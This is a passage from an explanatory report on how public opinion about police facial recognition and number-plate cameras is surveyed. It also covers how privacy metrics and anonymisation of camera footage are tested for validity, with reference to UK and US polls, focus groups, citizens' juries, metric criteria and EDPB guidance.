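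That makes 21% who might change their plans, which is a lot for a technology that 64% support. The figure could be too high, since people who consider changing their plans may not do so. It could also be too low, because the question came straight after the scenario in which officers find a vulnerable person and check on their wellbeing, which probably made the van seem more benign than the scenario about suspects.

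Asking about past behaviour avoids some of the guesswork. In the United States, the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that 11.6% of respondents had rethought a route or a trip in the previous year because they were worried about the cameras. This figure is not comparable with the earlier one, because the countries and technologies differ. Memory is also imperfect, and people who dislike the cameras may be quick to recall a detour.

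An operator could check survey answers about avoiding a station against its own records. If 4% of people really avoided a station with 50,000 visitors a day, the ticket gates would count about 2,000 fewer people on days when the police had announced a deployment. The count might still not fall, because many commuters have no alternative.

### Comfort stayed level while trust fell

Ritchie and Gray, psychologists at the universities of Lincoln and Reading, asked the same questions in 2020 and in January 2026.

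| Answer | 2020 (1,107 people, UK) | 2026 (1,001 people, England and Wales) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists | 79% | almost 80% |
| Trusts the police to use facial recognition responsibly | 63% | about 55% |
| Supports its use in criminal investigations | 90% | 89% |
| Supports its use to find missing people | 86% | 89% |

If both samples were random, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so a fall of 8 points in trust looks real. The 2020 survey included Scotland and Northern Ireland, but this cannot explain the fall, because those two nations have only about 11% of the UK's population. Even if everyone there had trusted the police, trust in England and Wales would have been above 55% in 2020. A change in how the researchers recruited respondents, or in who agreed to answer, could still account for part of the fall.

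Comfort did not fall with trust, but the Home Office figures suggest that any fall would have been small. In those figures, support was about 31 points higher among people who trusted the police than among people who did not. If 8% of the population moved from the first group to the second and took on its views, overall support would drop by only about 2.5 points, which samples of 1,000 people cannot reliably detect. This assumes that general trust in the police works like trust in their use of cameras, which neither survey tested.

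The trust figure is probably a more useful warning to operators than the comfort figure. Comfort with watchlist searches reflects approval of their purpose, catching criminals, which hardly anyone objects to. Trust concerns what happens to everybody else's data, which the public cannot check. An operator who tracked only comfort from 2020 to 2026 would have thought that nothing had changed.

### Five American polls on number-plate readers

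In the United States, poll results on one surveillance technology have varied widely. The polls were mostly about Flock, a company whose cameras record the number plates and other characteristics of passing vehicles. By September 2026, candidates from both parties were campaigning against the network, according to AP's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026). The company had also been in the news because police officers had misused the system.

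In August, the polling company CivicScience found more support for automated police license plate readers than opposition to them. A YouGov survey of 20,000 people for The Washington Post found more opposition than support, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. The National Policing Institute, a research body that works with police forces, surveyed 1,435 adults and found a majority opposed. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), based on 1,000 registered voters surveyed between 10 and 14 September, also found a majority opposed. In Wisconsin, Styf's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of voters in the Marquette poll, given a choice of two statements, chose the one against the cameras.

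The last column of the table leaves out everybody who was undecided or gave no opinion. The two percentages for Navigator Research are calculated from its published figures, a gap of 23 points and 17% unsure.

| Poll | What it asked about | Support | Oppose | Opposed, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivicScience | Plate readers "such as Flock Safety" | 43% | 36% | 46% |
| YouGov | Flock's cameras in their communities | 38% | 46% | 55% |
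| National Policing Institute | Police use in their community | 34.6% | 54.4% | 61% |
| Navigator Research | Police use of Flock cameras | about 30% | about 53% | 64% |
| Marquette (Wisconsin) | A privacy violation or an important police tool | 37% | 63% | 63% |

The Wisconsin result looks like the most hostile of the five, but the pollster gave people only two answers. Two of the national polls come within two points of it when undecided respondents are excluded. The pollster also told Wisconsin voters, before they chose, that Flock has 120,000 cameras that allow the company and the police to track vehicles. The two answers don't exclude each other, since a person can think that the cameras both help detectives and violate privacy.

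Opposition may have grown as the stories spread, which would partly explain the order of the polls. It is hard to be sure because the pollster, the question and the sample also changed. YouGov's own trend is better evidence of growing opposition, since a majority of its respondents had favoured the cameras a year earlier.

Reporters can add their own errors. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* puts opposition at 47% in its headline and then summarises this as "most Americans", although 47% is less than half, even if it is more than the share in favour.

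### Opposing the cameras and wanting to keep them

In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54% of respondents opposed police use of plate readers, yet nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes, according to Police1's *Survey* (2026), an article on a news site for police officers. These answers seem contradictory, but at least one respondent in eight must have given both, because the two shares add up to more than 100%.

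A person can consistently tell a survey that they oppose police cameras and that they want to keep their local camera programme. The first question asks for a judgement about the technology, and the second asks whether to undo something the local police already have. Someone might not have chosen the cameras but see no point in wasting them. The second answer also depends on whether "keeping" a programme allows for new limits on it. A mayor could truthfully quote the first figure to support cancelling the contract or the second to support renewing it.

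Purpose had an even larger effect than in the British survey. Of the respondents, 88.3% accepted using the cameras to find missing or abducted children, and 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. To find a car with a missing child in it, a camera has to record every car, and the same records could be searched for cars outside a protest. People who accept the first use and reject the second are accepting the recording and relying on a rule about searches, so their answers depend on trust, which the question does not mention.

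The institute concludes that messages do little to change people's views, but that better governance does change them. It tested the first claim by showing people accurate but one-sided arguments, and found shifts of −4.4 and +3.0 points. If the survey had divided its respondents into three equal groups, each shift would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so an effect of 10 points would still be possible. The evidence for the second claim is people's predictions about themselves. After picking safeguards, 57.5% said their support would increase if their police adopted them, but it would be strange to pick a safeguard and then say it would make no difference. A fair comparison would describe a police force with independent audits to some people and the same force without them to others, and ask both groups the same question.

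### How long to keep the data

Surveys can find majority support for very different limits on how long data is kept. In New Jersey, News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026) reports that 66% of 1,400 people wanted all number-plate data deleted after six months. In a national Harris Poll, described by TechBuzz News (2026), 67% wanted data on vehicles not under suspicion deleted immediately or within 30 days. The populations and questions differ, but the two results would support limits that differ by a factor of six. Respondents probably want some limit but have no particular number in mind, so the limit named in the question strongly affects the result.

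Offering a middle option has a similar effect. The Highland County Press' *Poll* reports that most registered voters want the cameras used only for serious crimes or emergencies, or with limits to protect privacy. In most of the other polls, someone with that view would have to choose support or opposition, and could reasonably choose either.

Who is in a sample matters more than how large it is. YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys online. With 20,000 respondents, the random error is under 1 point, but the main risk is bias in who answers. If the public is evenly divided and people who dislike the cameras are 20% more likely to answer, the poll will show about 55% opposed, whether 1,000 people answer or 20,000. The Home Office's smaller sample is more trustworthy because researchers chose whom to invite instead of relying on people who had signed up.

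### Who pays for the question

Companies that sell cameras tend to publish favorable survey results about them. Hanwha Vision, a camera maker, found that 77.9% of 1,000 adults supported number-plate readers, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?*. LVT, which sells security cameras, commissioned a survey from the Harris Poll and published the results on its website in *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026).

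A survey's choice of questions can favour its sponsor even when every answer is genuine. The Harris Poll asked whether people had opted out of civic activities because they worried about their safety, and 67% of Generation Z said they had. The Home Office and the National Policing Institute asked whether people stayed away because of the cameras. Yes answers to the first question give a reason to buy cameras, while yes answers to the second give a reason to hesitate. A neutral survey would ask both and compare the answers.

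The most popular safeguard also differs between surveys. In Hanwha's survey, 28.7% chose public reports on how the data had been used as the best way to restore trust, and only 16.4% chose independent audits, which ranked below written policies and automatic deletion. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 41.8% chose independent external audits. The two surveys offered different lists of safeguards and may have let each person pick a different number of options. A city deciding which safeguard to pay for should test its own list.

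The National Policing Institute, which sponsored the poll, works closely with police leaders, and its *Police Leaders Are Building Their Own License Plate Reader Safeguards* (2026) reports the views of the heads of 21 agencies. The poll still found a clear majority against the cameras, and this finding deserves a little more confidence because it goes against the sponsor's interest. The emphasis on governance over abolition deserves a little less because it suits the police.

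Navigator Research publishes both polls and advice on political messages. One of its questions set a safety argument against the claim that fighting crime should not require constant surveillance of everyone or collecting information on millions of innocent Americans, and 55% agreed with that claim. Few people would defend constant surveillance of the innocent, so the figure is perhaps surprisingly low. The result is useful to a campaign testing a slogan, but less useful for measuring what people think about a camera on their road.

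In Britain, the Home Office consulted police bodies and an official ethics group about its survey questions. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults, run by the university's Policy Institute with Liberty, a civil liberties campaign group. It covered what people know about the law, who belongs on a watchlist, whether the police should announce that they are scanning, and what might change the minds of supporters and opponents. The Home Office's published questions do not cover the law or safeguards. Each sponsor's choice of questions determines which findings exist, so it can influence the debate without distorting any answers.

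The most extreme cases are forms that only look like polls. Blue Wave America's *Official Flock Camera Poll* asks supporters of a Democratic fundraising group whether they worry that the Trump administration could use the cameras to watch Americans, then asks them for a donation. It has no representative sample, and every question pushes respondents toward the same view.

*Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026) reports that voters in some American communities rejected automated license plate readers in November 2026. A vote has consequences, so people have more reason to think before they answer than in a survey. However, it covers only those who turn out, in places where the cameras were already controversial, and Lipton writes for a digital rights group that opposes them.

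### How a focus group works

Survey percentages show how many people chose each answer, but not what they meant by it. To find that out, researchers run focus groups, usually of six to ten people. Random selection makes little sense for groups this small, so researchers choose participants with relevant experience.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, commissioned Revealing Reality's *Understanding the UK public's views and experiences of biometric technologies*. The researchers held remote sessions in each of the four UK nations and met three further kinds of group in person: Muslim women, people with experience of the criminal justice system, and people with little or no access to digital technology. A survey of 3,216 people followed.

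A national survey would include too few people from most of these groups to analyse, and the Home Office's online questionnaire probably missed people who do not use the internet. The groups might also raise concerns that no survey lists. For instance, a woman who wears a face veil may wonder whether an officer will ask her to remove it after an alert, which none of the twelve concerns in the Home Office's list covers. Holding the discussions before the survey lets the researchers add such concerns to the questionnaire.

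In a focus group, a moderator introduces the technology and works through a list of topics, ideally asking open questions before offering examples. Participants respond to each other, which brings out reasons that a questionnaire would not, but a confident speaker can also sway the others. Grouping people with similar experiences helps reduce this influence. A man with a criminal record may speak more freely about the police among others who have one, but the researchers then don't see how he and a shop owner would answer each other.

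The researchers then transcribe the recordings and code them, which means giving each passage one or more labels, such as "fears misuse by staff" or "wants a sign". They group the labels into themes. Two people often code the same passages separately, to check that the labels do not depend on who applies them. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

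Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one expresses distrust of the police. One says yes to 30, the other says yes to 25, and they agree on 85. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would agree on average on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 60% of passages. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, which is lower than the raw agreement of 0.85 because it discounts agreement expected by chance. Some qualitative researchers reject kappa because they see coding as interpretation and expect two thoughtful readers to notice different things. They then need to publish enough of the transcripts for others to judge the interpretation.

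Focus group findings are most open to error at the reporting stage. If 8 of 10 participants disliked the cameras, "80%" would not be a reliable estimate of public opinion, because the participants were not chosen at random and heard one another's opinions. Words such as "many" and "some" avoid this problem but don't tell the reader how many participants held a view. Researchers also choose which quotations to include, and a vivid remark from one person can easily be mistaken for the view of the whole group.

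Focus groups can change how a survey result is interpreted. Many of the British participants in Ritchie and Gray's focus groups in 2020 thought that facial recognition was science fiction, "something that only exists in the movies". In the survey from the same year, 79% were comfortable with watchlist searches. If many of those respondents also thought the technology did not exist, they were comfortable only with an idea. The figure stayed level from 2020 to 2026, but people may have gone from being comfortable with an idea to being comfortable with a real system.

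### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury goes further than a focus group. Its members meet for several days, hear and question specialists, discuss the issue among themselves and write recommendations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, ran one in 2020 called the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Fifty members of the public considered which uses of technologies such as face recognition are acceptable, and the institute published their recommendations the next year.

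The Council's members called for stronger laws on biometric technology, an independent body to oversee its use, and minimum standards for how organisations design and deploy it. They had time to work out what they would want in return for their agreement, which a question asking only whether they supported or opposed the technology would not have captured. Survey designers could have asked whether people favour an independent overseer, and most would probably have said yes, but someone would have had to think of that option first.

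The jury's size of 50 matters less than it would in a poll, because a jury gives some idea of what people might think if they knew more, while a survey measures what they think now. A vote among the members would be a poor estimate of national opinion. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the members have heard days of evidence that the public has not. A police force that relies on the jury alone may be surprised by the public reaction, while a survey alone may not prepare it for how opinion changes when people learn how the system works.

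### How a briefing can steer a group

Participants can only weigh the facts they are given. For example, organisers could tell one group that the railway pilot's cameras scanned more than half a million faces and raised a single false alert, and tell another that six months of scanning cost about £321,000 and led to no arrests. Both briefings would be accurate, but the two groups would probably form different opinions of the pilot.

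Explanations of the technology can mislead in the same way. Ritchie and Gray call it a common misconception that facial recognition captures and stores an image of a person's face, because the software converts the face into numbers. This is true of the matching step, but a participant told only this could wrongly conclude that the police had kept no pictures from the railway pilot.

Ritchie and Gray suggest that the police and the Home Office should do more to inform people, because public understanding lags behind the technology. In the Home Office survey, however, men, Black people, people with degrees and people who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual were all more likely to have heard a lot about police use of facial recognition, and also more likely to oppose it. Older people had heard more too, but they supported it more. These are only patterns across groups, but they suggest that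 better information, though worth having, may not raise support.

Organisers can limit the steering by having supporters and critics of the cameras approve the briefing together and each choose some of the speakers. They can also publish the material, so that outsiders can look for what is missing, and record each member's opinion before the briefing, after it and after the discussion, to see which stage changed people's minds. The most direct test is to run two juries with the same question and different briefings. If both ask for an independent overseer, the recommendation probably comes from the members. If only one does, it may have come from the briefing. A second jury doubles the cost, which is probably why organisers seldom run one.

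## Testing whether the metrics are valid

An instrument is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is consistent but not valid. Privacy metrics and questionnaires can fail in similar ways, so researchers have begun to test them as well as the cameras.

### Four criteria for a metric

A privacy metric should show less privacy when the attacker becomes stronger. Wagner's *Evaluating the Strength of Genomic Privacy Metrics* (2016) introduced this criterion, called monotonicity, for genetic data. *On the Strength of Privacy Metrics for Vehicular Communication* (Zhao and Wagner, 2018) added three more criteria, using the case of cars that broadcast their positions to one another and an attacker who tracks each car from the broadcasts.

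| Criterion | What a good metric does | How to calculate the score | A failure on a camera system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Shows less privacy as the attacker gets stronger | Points for each step in the attacker's strength | A better recogniser makes a blur look safer |
| Extent | Spreads its values over a wide range | Standard deviation of the values | Every filter scores between 0.99 and 1 |
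| Evenness | Fills that range evenly | Closeness to a uniform distribution | Nearly everyone scores 0 or 1 |
| Shared value range | Uses the same range in every setting | Share of the metric's whole range that each setting covers | Scores reach 120 at one station and 800 at another |

Extent and evenness matter for comparisons within one place, such as two entrances to a station, and a shared value range matters when comparing different places. Zhao and Wagner consider monotonicity the most important, because a metric without it can make a weak protection look strong.

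A developer can put results on a shared scale by dividing each one by its maximum. Normalised entropy, for example, is the attacker's uncertainty divided by the largest possible uncertainty, so it always lies between 0 and 1. But the same score of 0.5 is equivalent to 4 equally likely candidates in an office of 16 people and to 100 in a crowd of 10,000, which makes the office worker much easier to find.

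### A metric that moves the wrong way

Suppose three attackers try to name the people in the same blurred clips. One metric is the share of people each attacker names correctly. The other is the anonymity set size, the number of candidates to whom the attacker gives a probability above zero. The figures are invented.

| Attacker | People named correctly | Anonymity set size |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser trained on clear faces | 10% | 5 |
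| Recogniser retrained on blurred faces | 35% | 12 |
| Retrained recogniser with more photographs of each person | 60% | 30 |

The anonymity set is larger for the strongest recogniser because it usually ranks the right person first but leaves a tiny probability on many others. The weakest confidently rules out nearly everybody, often including the right person. An operator who looked only at the anonymity set would conclude that people have six times as much privacy against the strongest recogniser as against the weakest, when the strongest in fact identifies six times as many of them.

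This happened in the car study. On US Highway 101 at 8.20 one morning, the average anonymity set rose from 91 cars for a fairly weak attacker to 133 for one three levels stronger, then fell to about 3 for the strongest. In San Francisco at 8 am, the metric worked properly, falling steadily from 26 to 2 as the attacker improved.

To score monotonicity, Zhao and Wagner used two statistical tests to compare a metric's average values at each pair of neighbouring levels of attacker strength. A metric gained a point for a significant change in the right direction, lost a point for one in the wrong direction, and lost 0.2 for no significant change. It lost two more points each time the direction reversed, because a metric that peaks can give the same value for a strong and a weak attacker. They rescaled the totals from 0 to 1. The anonymity set scored 0.51 on the highway and 1.00 in San Francisco.

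The ranking of attackers by strength has to be independent of the metric being tested. Zhao and Wagner created different attackers by varying the settings of a tracking program, and confirmed their ranking by checking how likely each version was to continue a car's track correctly. That check is a kind of success metric, so it gives similar metrics a slight advantage in the test.

They also varied only the attacker and applied no protection, because they reasoned that strong protection has much the same effect as a weak attacker. That is doubtful for video in which artificial people replace the real ones. Showing someone in a different coat makes a recogniser give wrong answers with high confidence, whereas heavy noise lowers its confidence. A test for camera systems should vary both the attacker and the protection.

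### Why one metric is not enough

Zhao and Wagner tested 41 metrics in 15 traffic conditions, and none scored highest on every criterion. Entropy had the highest average score for monotonicity but middling scores for extent and evenness. Incorrectness, the probability that the attacker gives to wrong answers, had the highest total score, 3.29 out of 4, but its lead over several other metrics was not statistically significant. Some metrics that researchers had used to evaluate privacy protections for cars, including the longest time an attacker can track a car, averaged below 0.5 for monotonicity.

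The ranking was very different when Zhao and Wagner (2019), in *Using Metrics Suites to Improve the Measurement of Privacy in Graphs*, tested 26 metrics on anonymised networks of people, such as who emails whom. They controlled the attacker's strength by how much of the original network they revealed, so they didn't need another metric to check the order of attacker strengths. The attacker's success rate did very well, while entropy and anonymity set size, which had both done well for cars, did poorly.

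One reason was that the attacker spread tiny probabilities over a huge number of people. In one case, entropy became monotonic only after the researchers ignored every probability below 1%, which discarded 97% of the attacker's estimate. Some of the attack programs also processed people in groups of 100, so the anonymity set could never exceed 100, and a buyer might mistake that software limit for a measurement of privacy.

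Both studies recommend using several metrics together, which Zhao and Wagner call a metrics suite. They advise choosing metrics with high monotonicity, from different categories, with some suited to comparisons within a place and others to comparisons between places. Different categories matter because five versions of entropy would tend to be wrong in the same way. Their example for cars doesn't quite follow this advice, because it includes a metric whose monotonicity they had criticised, the time during which the attacker is sure of a car's identity.

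A suite's results can be listed separately or combined into a single score. For the networks, Zhao and Wagner used a weighted product, which raises each metric to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Suppose two metrics with equal weights give a filter 0.9 and 0.1, where 1 means full privacy. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the weighted product is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so a good result does less to hide a bad one. Their suites were more monotonic than the best single metric. *Designing Strong Privacy Metrics Suites Using Evolutionary Optimization* (Wagner and Yevseyeva, 2020) later used an algorithm to search for good combinations, and the resulting suites beat earlier ones for genetic data, networks and cars.

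None of this work used video, and the results for cars and networks differ too much to assume that either ranking holds for cameras. An operator could run a small version of the test by attacking the same footage three times, with a ready-made recogniser, with a retrained one, and with the retrained one plus the staff rota, then dropping any metric whose privacy score rises as the attacks improve.

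### What no test can observe

A metric can pass all four criteria and still give the wrong figure. A thermometer that is ten degrees off is still monotonic if its reading always rises with the temperature. Checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the true temperature, and a comparison like that is hardly ever possible for privacy. A stalker who identifies a woman from a blurred clip does not report it, and she may never find out. Testers know who is in their own clips, but not how often real attackers succeed.

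Many benchmarks use sharp photographs of celebrities, who are easier to recognise than commuters on a station camera. But commuters come back at the same time every day, which makes them easier to identify. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, so a benchmark may overstate the risk of identification at one station and understate it at another.

Results also go out of date, because a rate reflects the recognisers available at the time of the test. The retraining experiments showed how much a better attacker can change the rate. A published rate should therefore include the test date and the recogniser's name, and the operator should keep repeating the test on any footage it still stores.

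An operator could publish protected clips of volunteers who have agreed to take the risk, and pay anyone who names them, to get a better estimate of how often people can be identified. If nobody named any of 300 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no successes among 300 people about 5% of the time.

### Privacy measurement as metrology

Metrology is the science of measurement, which makes it possible for a kilogram to mean the same in two laboratories. Balestrieri, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Measuring Privacy*, propose holding privacy metrics to its standards. They would require:

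- a measurand, meaning a clearly defined quantity to measure
- a common unit or scale
- an estimate of uncertainty
- repeatability, so that the same test gives the same result twice, and reproducibility, so that other testers get it too
- traceability, which for privacy would mean agreed test datasets and attack models

Some critics object that many familiar privacy figures are settings rather than measurements. An engineer chooses the k in k-anonymity or the ε in differential privacy before seeing any results. Neither number measures what an attacker learned from a particular dataset, so attaching an uncertainty to it makes no sense. Experts also disagree on what the settings should be. Balestrieri and colleagues report that k is most often 3 or 5, while under other guidance even 10 is too low.

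A re-identification rate is much closer to a measurement, with a natural unit of people identified per hundred by a specified attacker. Its statistical uncertainty is easy to estimate. Aufschläger and colleagues' rank-1 rate of 16.9% came from 1,400 probes, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if the probes are independent. Because they show only 700 people, the margin is closer to 3.

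That margin covers only chance variation within one test. In three tests with body recognisers, the rank-1 rate for DeepPrivacy2 ranged from 8.6% to 33.1%. A metrologist would say that the tests had not measured the same quantity. A 2-point margin next to either figure would be correct but would mislead someone deciding whether to buy the program.

Traceability is harder for privacy than for weight because a reference attacker becomes obsolete within a few years, while a reference kilogram should stay the same for decades. Testing against a fixed attacker would let buyers compare a 2026 product with a 2029 one, but only testing against the best current attacker would show how much risk people face. Testers could reasonably report results from both tests.

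Balestrieri and colleagues suggest that a weighted combination of existing metrics, on a scale such as 0 to 1, could become a standard measure of effective privacy. They acknowledge the danger of a "patchwork index" whose parts have different meanings, and they have not yet tested the idea on data. The standards for uncertainty and reference tests seem more useful than the index. Wagner and Boiten point out that figures in the same unit can be added and compared, but that combining figures in different units is dubious. A commuter also could not tell from a score of 0.7 whether to worry about hackers or about her colleagues.

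### The legal test of anonymity

An operator may want a measured rate mainly to show that its footage is anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The legal test is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

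The European Commission had proposed a new definition of personal data, centred on what each organisation can do itself. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft from the member states had removed the new definition (EDRi, 2026). The member states settled their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing test applies for now.

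The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 explain how to apply it. They update three criteria from 2014. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that one of them, "No Singling Out", became "No Record Isolation". Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The table matches each criterion with the closest metrics.

| Criterion | Requirement | Closest metrics for footage |
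|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of details belongs to only one person | Group size, k-anonymity, unicity |
| No Linkage | Nobody can connect the data with other data about the same person | Re-identification rate, unlinkability score |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Attribute and membership inference above chance |

Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the organisation must check whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. In the guidelines' example, a street camera films many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person doing both, so that description identifies the person.

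Video will probably almost always fail the first criterion, because a few seconds of it show so much detail about clothes, build and movement that hardly any two figures match. The outcome for most protected footage would then depend on the further examination. An hourly count of passengers is much more likely to pass.

The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody will bother to attack, because motives are hard to prove and can change. Wagner and Boiten recommend assuming that a motivated attacker exists. Both positions weaken the argument that blurring is enough because few people would retrain a recogniser. A contract that forbids recipients to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban, and even a legal ban counts for little if there is good evidence that people will ignore it.

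### Can a rate settle the question?

A low average identification rate does not prove that footage is anonymous, because the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in it, and an attack with a low average may still identify a few people every time.

The rate also does not show how sure the attacker is. The EDPB gives the example of an attacker who correctly infers one employee's salary from a dataset but cannot tell which inference is correct. This does not violate the No Inference criterion. As with membership inference, testers should therefore also report how many people an attack identifies when the threshold is set so high that almost no wrong matches reach it.

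A re-identification test also assumes that the attacker already has the clip and a gallery of reference images, whereas the legal test covers the whole chain of events, including whether the attacker could get them. An attack that identifies 60% of people would be decisive for an employer with a staff directory, but may be irrelevant to a research institute that has no photographs of them and no realistic way to get any.

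A high success rate from an affordable attack is strong evidence that footage is not anonymous for anyone who could carry out that attack. A low rate is only part of the case that the footage is anonymous. The EDPB also states that anonymous data become personal again if identification becomes likely enough, and it expects AI, especially AI agents, to make attacks cheaper and faster.

### Whether survey answers mean the same in different groups

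A reliable survey scale can still mislead if two groups who feel the same way answer differently, so researchers test for measurement invariance. They fit the same factor model to each group, then check whether the items load equally strongly on the factor across groups and whether people with the same level of concern give the same average answer to each item.

Suppose a five-item scale of concern about cameras includes "I would worry about being stopped". People whom the police often stop may score one point higher on this item than others who are equally concerned about being recorded. That raises their scale average by 0.2 points. If a researcher finds a gap of 0.3 points between them and everyone else, two-thirds of it comes from this item. The item still describes a real harm, so the researcher should report it separately instead of deleting it.

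Testing whether a survey answer means the same thing to different groups requires several questions about the same feeling. The Home Office survey asked only one about each use of facial recognition, so researchers can't use it to test whether "sometimes acceptable" means the same to Black and white respondents, or to people who trust the police and people who don't. Interviews in which respondents explain their answers would help. For example, two people may both tick "not very much" when asked how much they trust the police, one because they think the police are honest but not competent, and the other because they think the opposite.

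### Whether answers predict behaviour

A survey answer can predict who is more likely to do something without predicting how many people will. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people tell a survey that they would avoid a station with facial recognition. The police then start scanning, and 10 of the 40 stay away, along with 20 of the other 960. Only 25% of those who said they would avoid the station did so, but that is about 12 times the rate among everyone else (2.1%), so the question identified a group with much stronger objections. Two-thirds of the people who stayed away had not said they would.

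To test whether survey answers about privacy predict whether people avoid a station with scanning, researchers would need to track respondents' later use of the station, with their consent, and compare them with people whose station has no scanning. Many commuters have no other route, so researchers could also check whether the answers predict complaints and requests for a copy of one's data, although people who know their rights are more likely to make such complaints and requests.

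### Should trust follow leakage?

People's trust in a system can easily fail to match how much it leaks about them. A commuter may trust a station because its notice mentions immediate deletion, although the video stays on a server for weeks. She may also distrust an advertising company's passenger counter that reveals almost nothing about her, because she dislikes advertising. Only her trust in the station is clearly a mistake, because it rests on a false belief about the video, while her dislike of advertising involves no false belief.

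Trust arguably should not depend only on leakage. Two police forces with identical cameras leak the same amount, but if only one has an independent auditor and punishes officers who misuse searches, it makes sense to trust that force more. People have to rely on trust most when insiders can see everything.

However, trust should still depend partly on leakage. If an operator keeps clear video when it only needs a count, people who know this could reasonably trust it less, because the choice reflects its priorities. If trust never responded to such facts, an operator could raise it with a reassuring sign instead of paying for better protection.

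Surveys often combine three answers that are better kept separate. People's beliefs about what an employee or a hacker could learn are about facts, so they should match the measured leakage. Their comfort should respond to those beliefs, but may also depend on the camera's purpose. Their trust in the operator can depend on its whole record. We cannot tell from the eight-point fall in trust between 2020 and 2026 whether people were reacting to leakage, because software, news and policing all changed during that time.

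The closest existing comparison found moderate agreement between software and viewers on the MediaEval filters, but those viewers judged how well a filter hid strangers, not whether they trusted the camera's operator.

### An experiment on calibration

People's beliefs are well calibrated if they rise and fall with the measured leakage and are about right on average. A researcher could test this as follows:

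1. Film volunteers with a test camera and make four versions of the system: clear video, blurred faces, artificial bodies, and a passenger count with no stored video.
2. Attack each version with several recognisers, including retrained ones, and record the highest share of people that an employee with a staff directory could identify.
3. Recruit 2,400 people from a random sample of the public and assign each of them at random to one version and one description. The description is either no information, a reassuring notice copied from a real operator, or a plain statement of the measured leakage.
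4. Ask how many of 100 people an employee could identify, then ask separately about comfort and about trust in the operator.
5. Tell everybody the true figures at the end.

Random assignment matters because operators who protect people's privacy well may also publicise their protections well. The effects of protection and publicity would then be impossible to separate in an ordinary survey.

The table shows invented results for the number of people in 100 whom an employee could identify.

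| Version | Measured | Average belief after the reassuring notice | Average belief after the plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| Blurred faces | 60 | 20 | 55 |
| Artificial bodies | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| Count only | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The researcher would fit a straight line to beliefs against measured leakage. If beliefs were perfectly calibrated, the line would have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. Here the slope is 0.89 after the plain statement and 0.38 after the reassuring notice. The notice misleads people most about blurred faces, where they believe an employee could identify 20 people in 100 and the true figure is 60. It also makes the passenger count seem riskier than it is, so an operator that had chosen the safest system would get little credit.

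The comfort and trust answers would then show whether accurate beliefs about leakage affect people's attitudes. If comfort rose as leakage fell, but only after the plain statement, people would evidently care about leakage and need to be told about it. If the plain statement corrected their beliefs but left their comfort unchanged, their objections would probably concern the system's purpose or operator, and better blurring would not address them.

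With 12 combinations, each group would have 200 people. Random variation alone could make the share who trust the operator differ by about 10 percentage points between two such groups. Comparing the descriptions across all four versions would put 800 people in each group and halve that difference.

The measured leakage would depend on the attacks used, so people whose sense of privacy matched it could become overconfident when a new recogniser appeared, even if their views had not changed. The participants would also be judging a system that had not recorded them. A stricter version would film people who had agreed to take part, tell them afterwards how many of them the attack had identified, and ask whether they would walk past the camera again.
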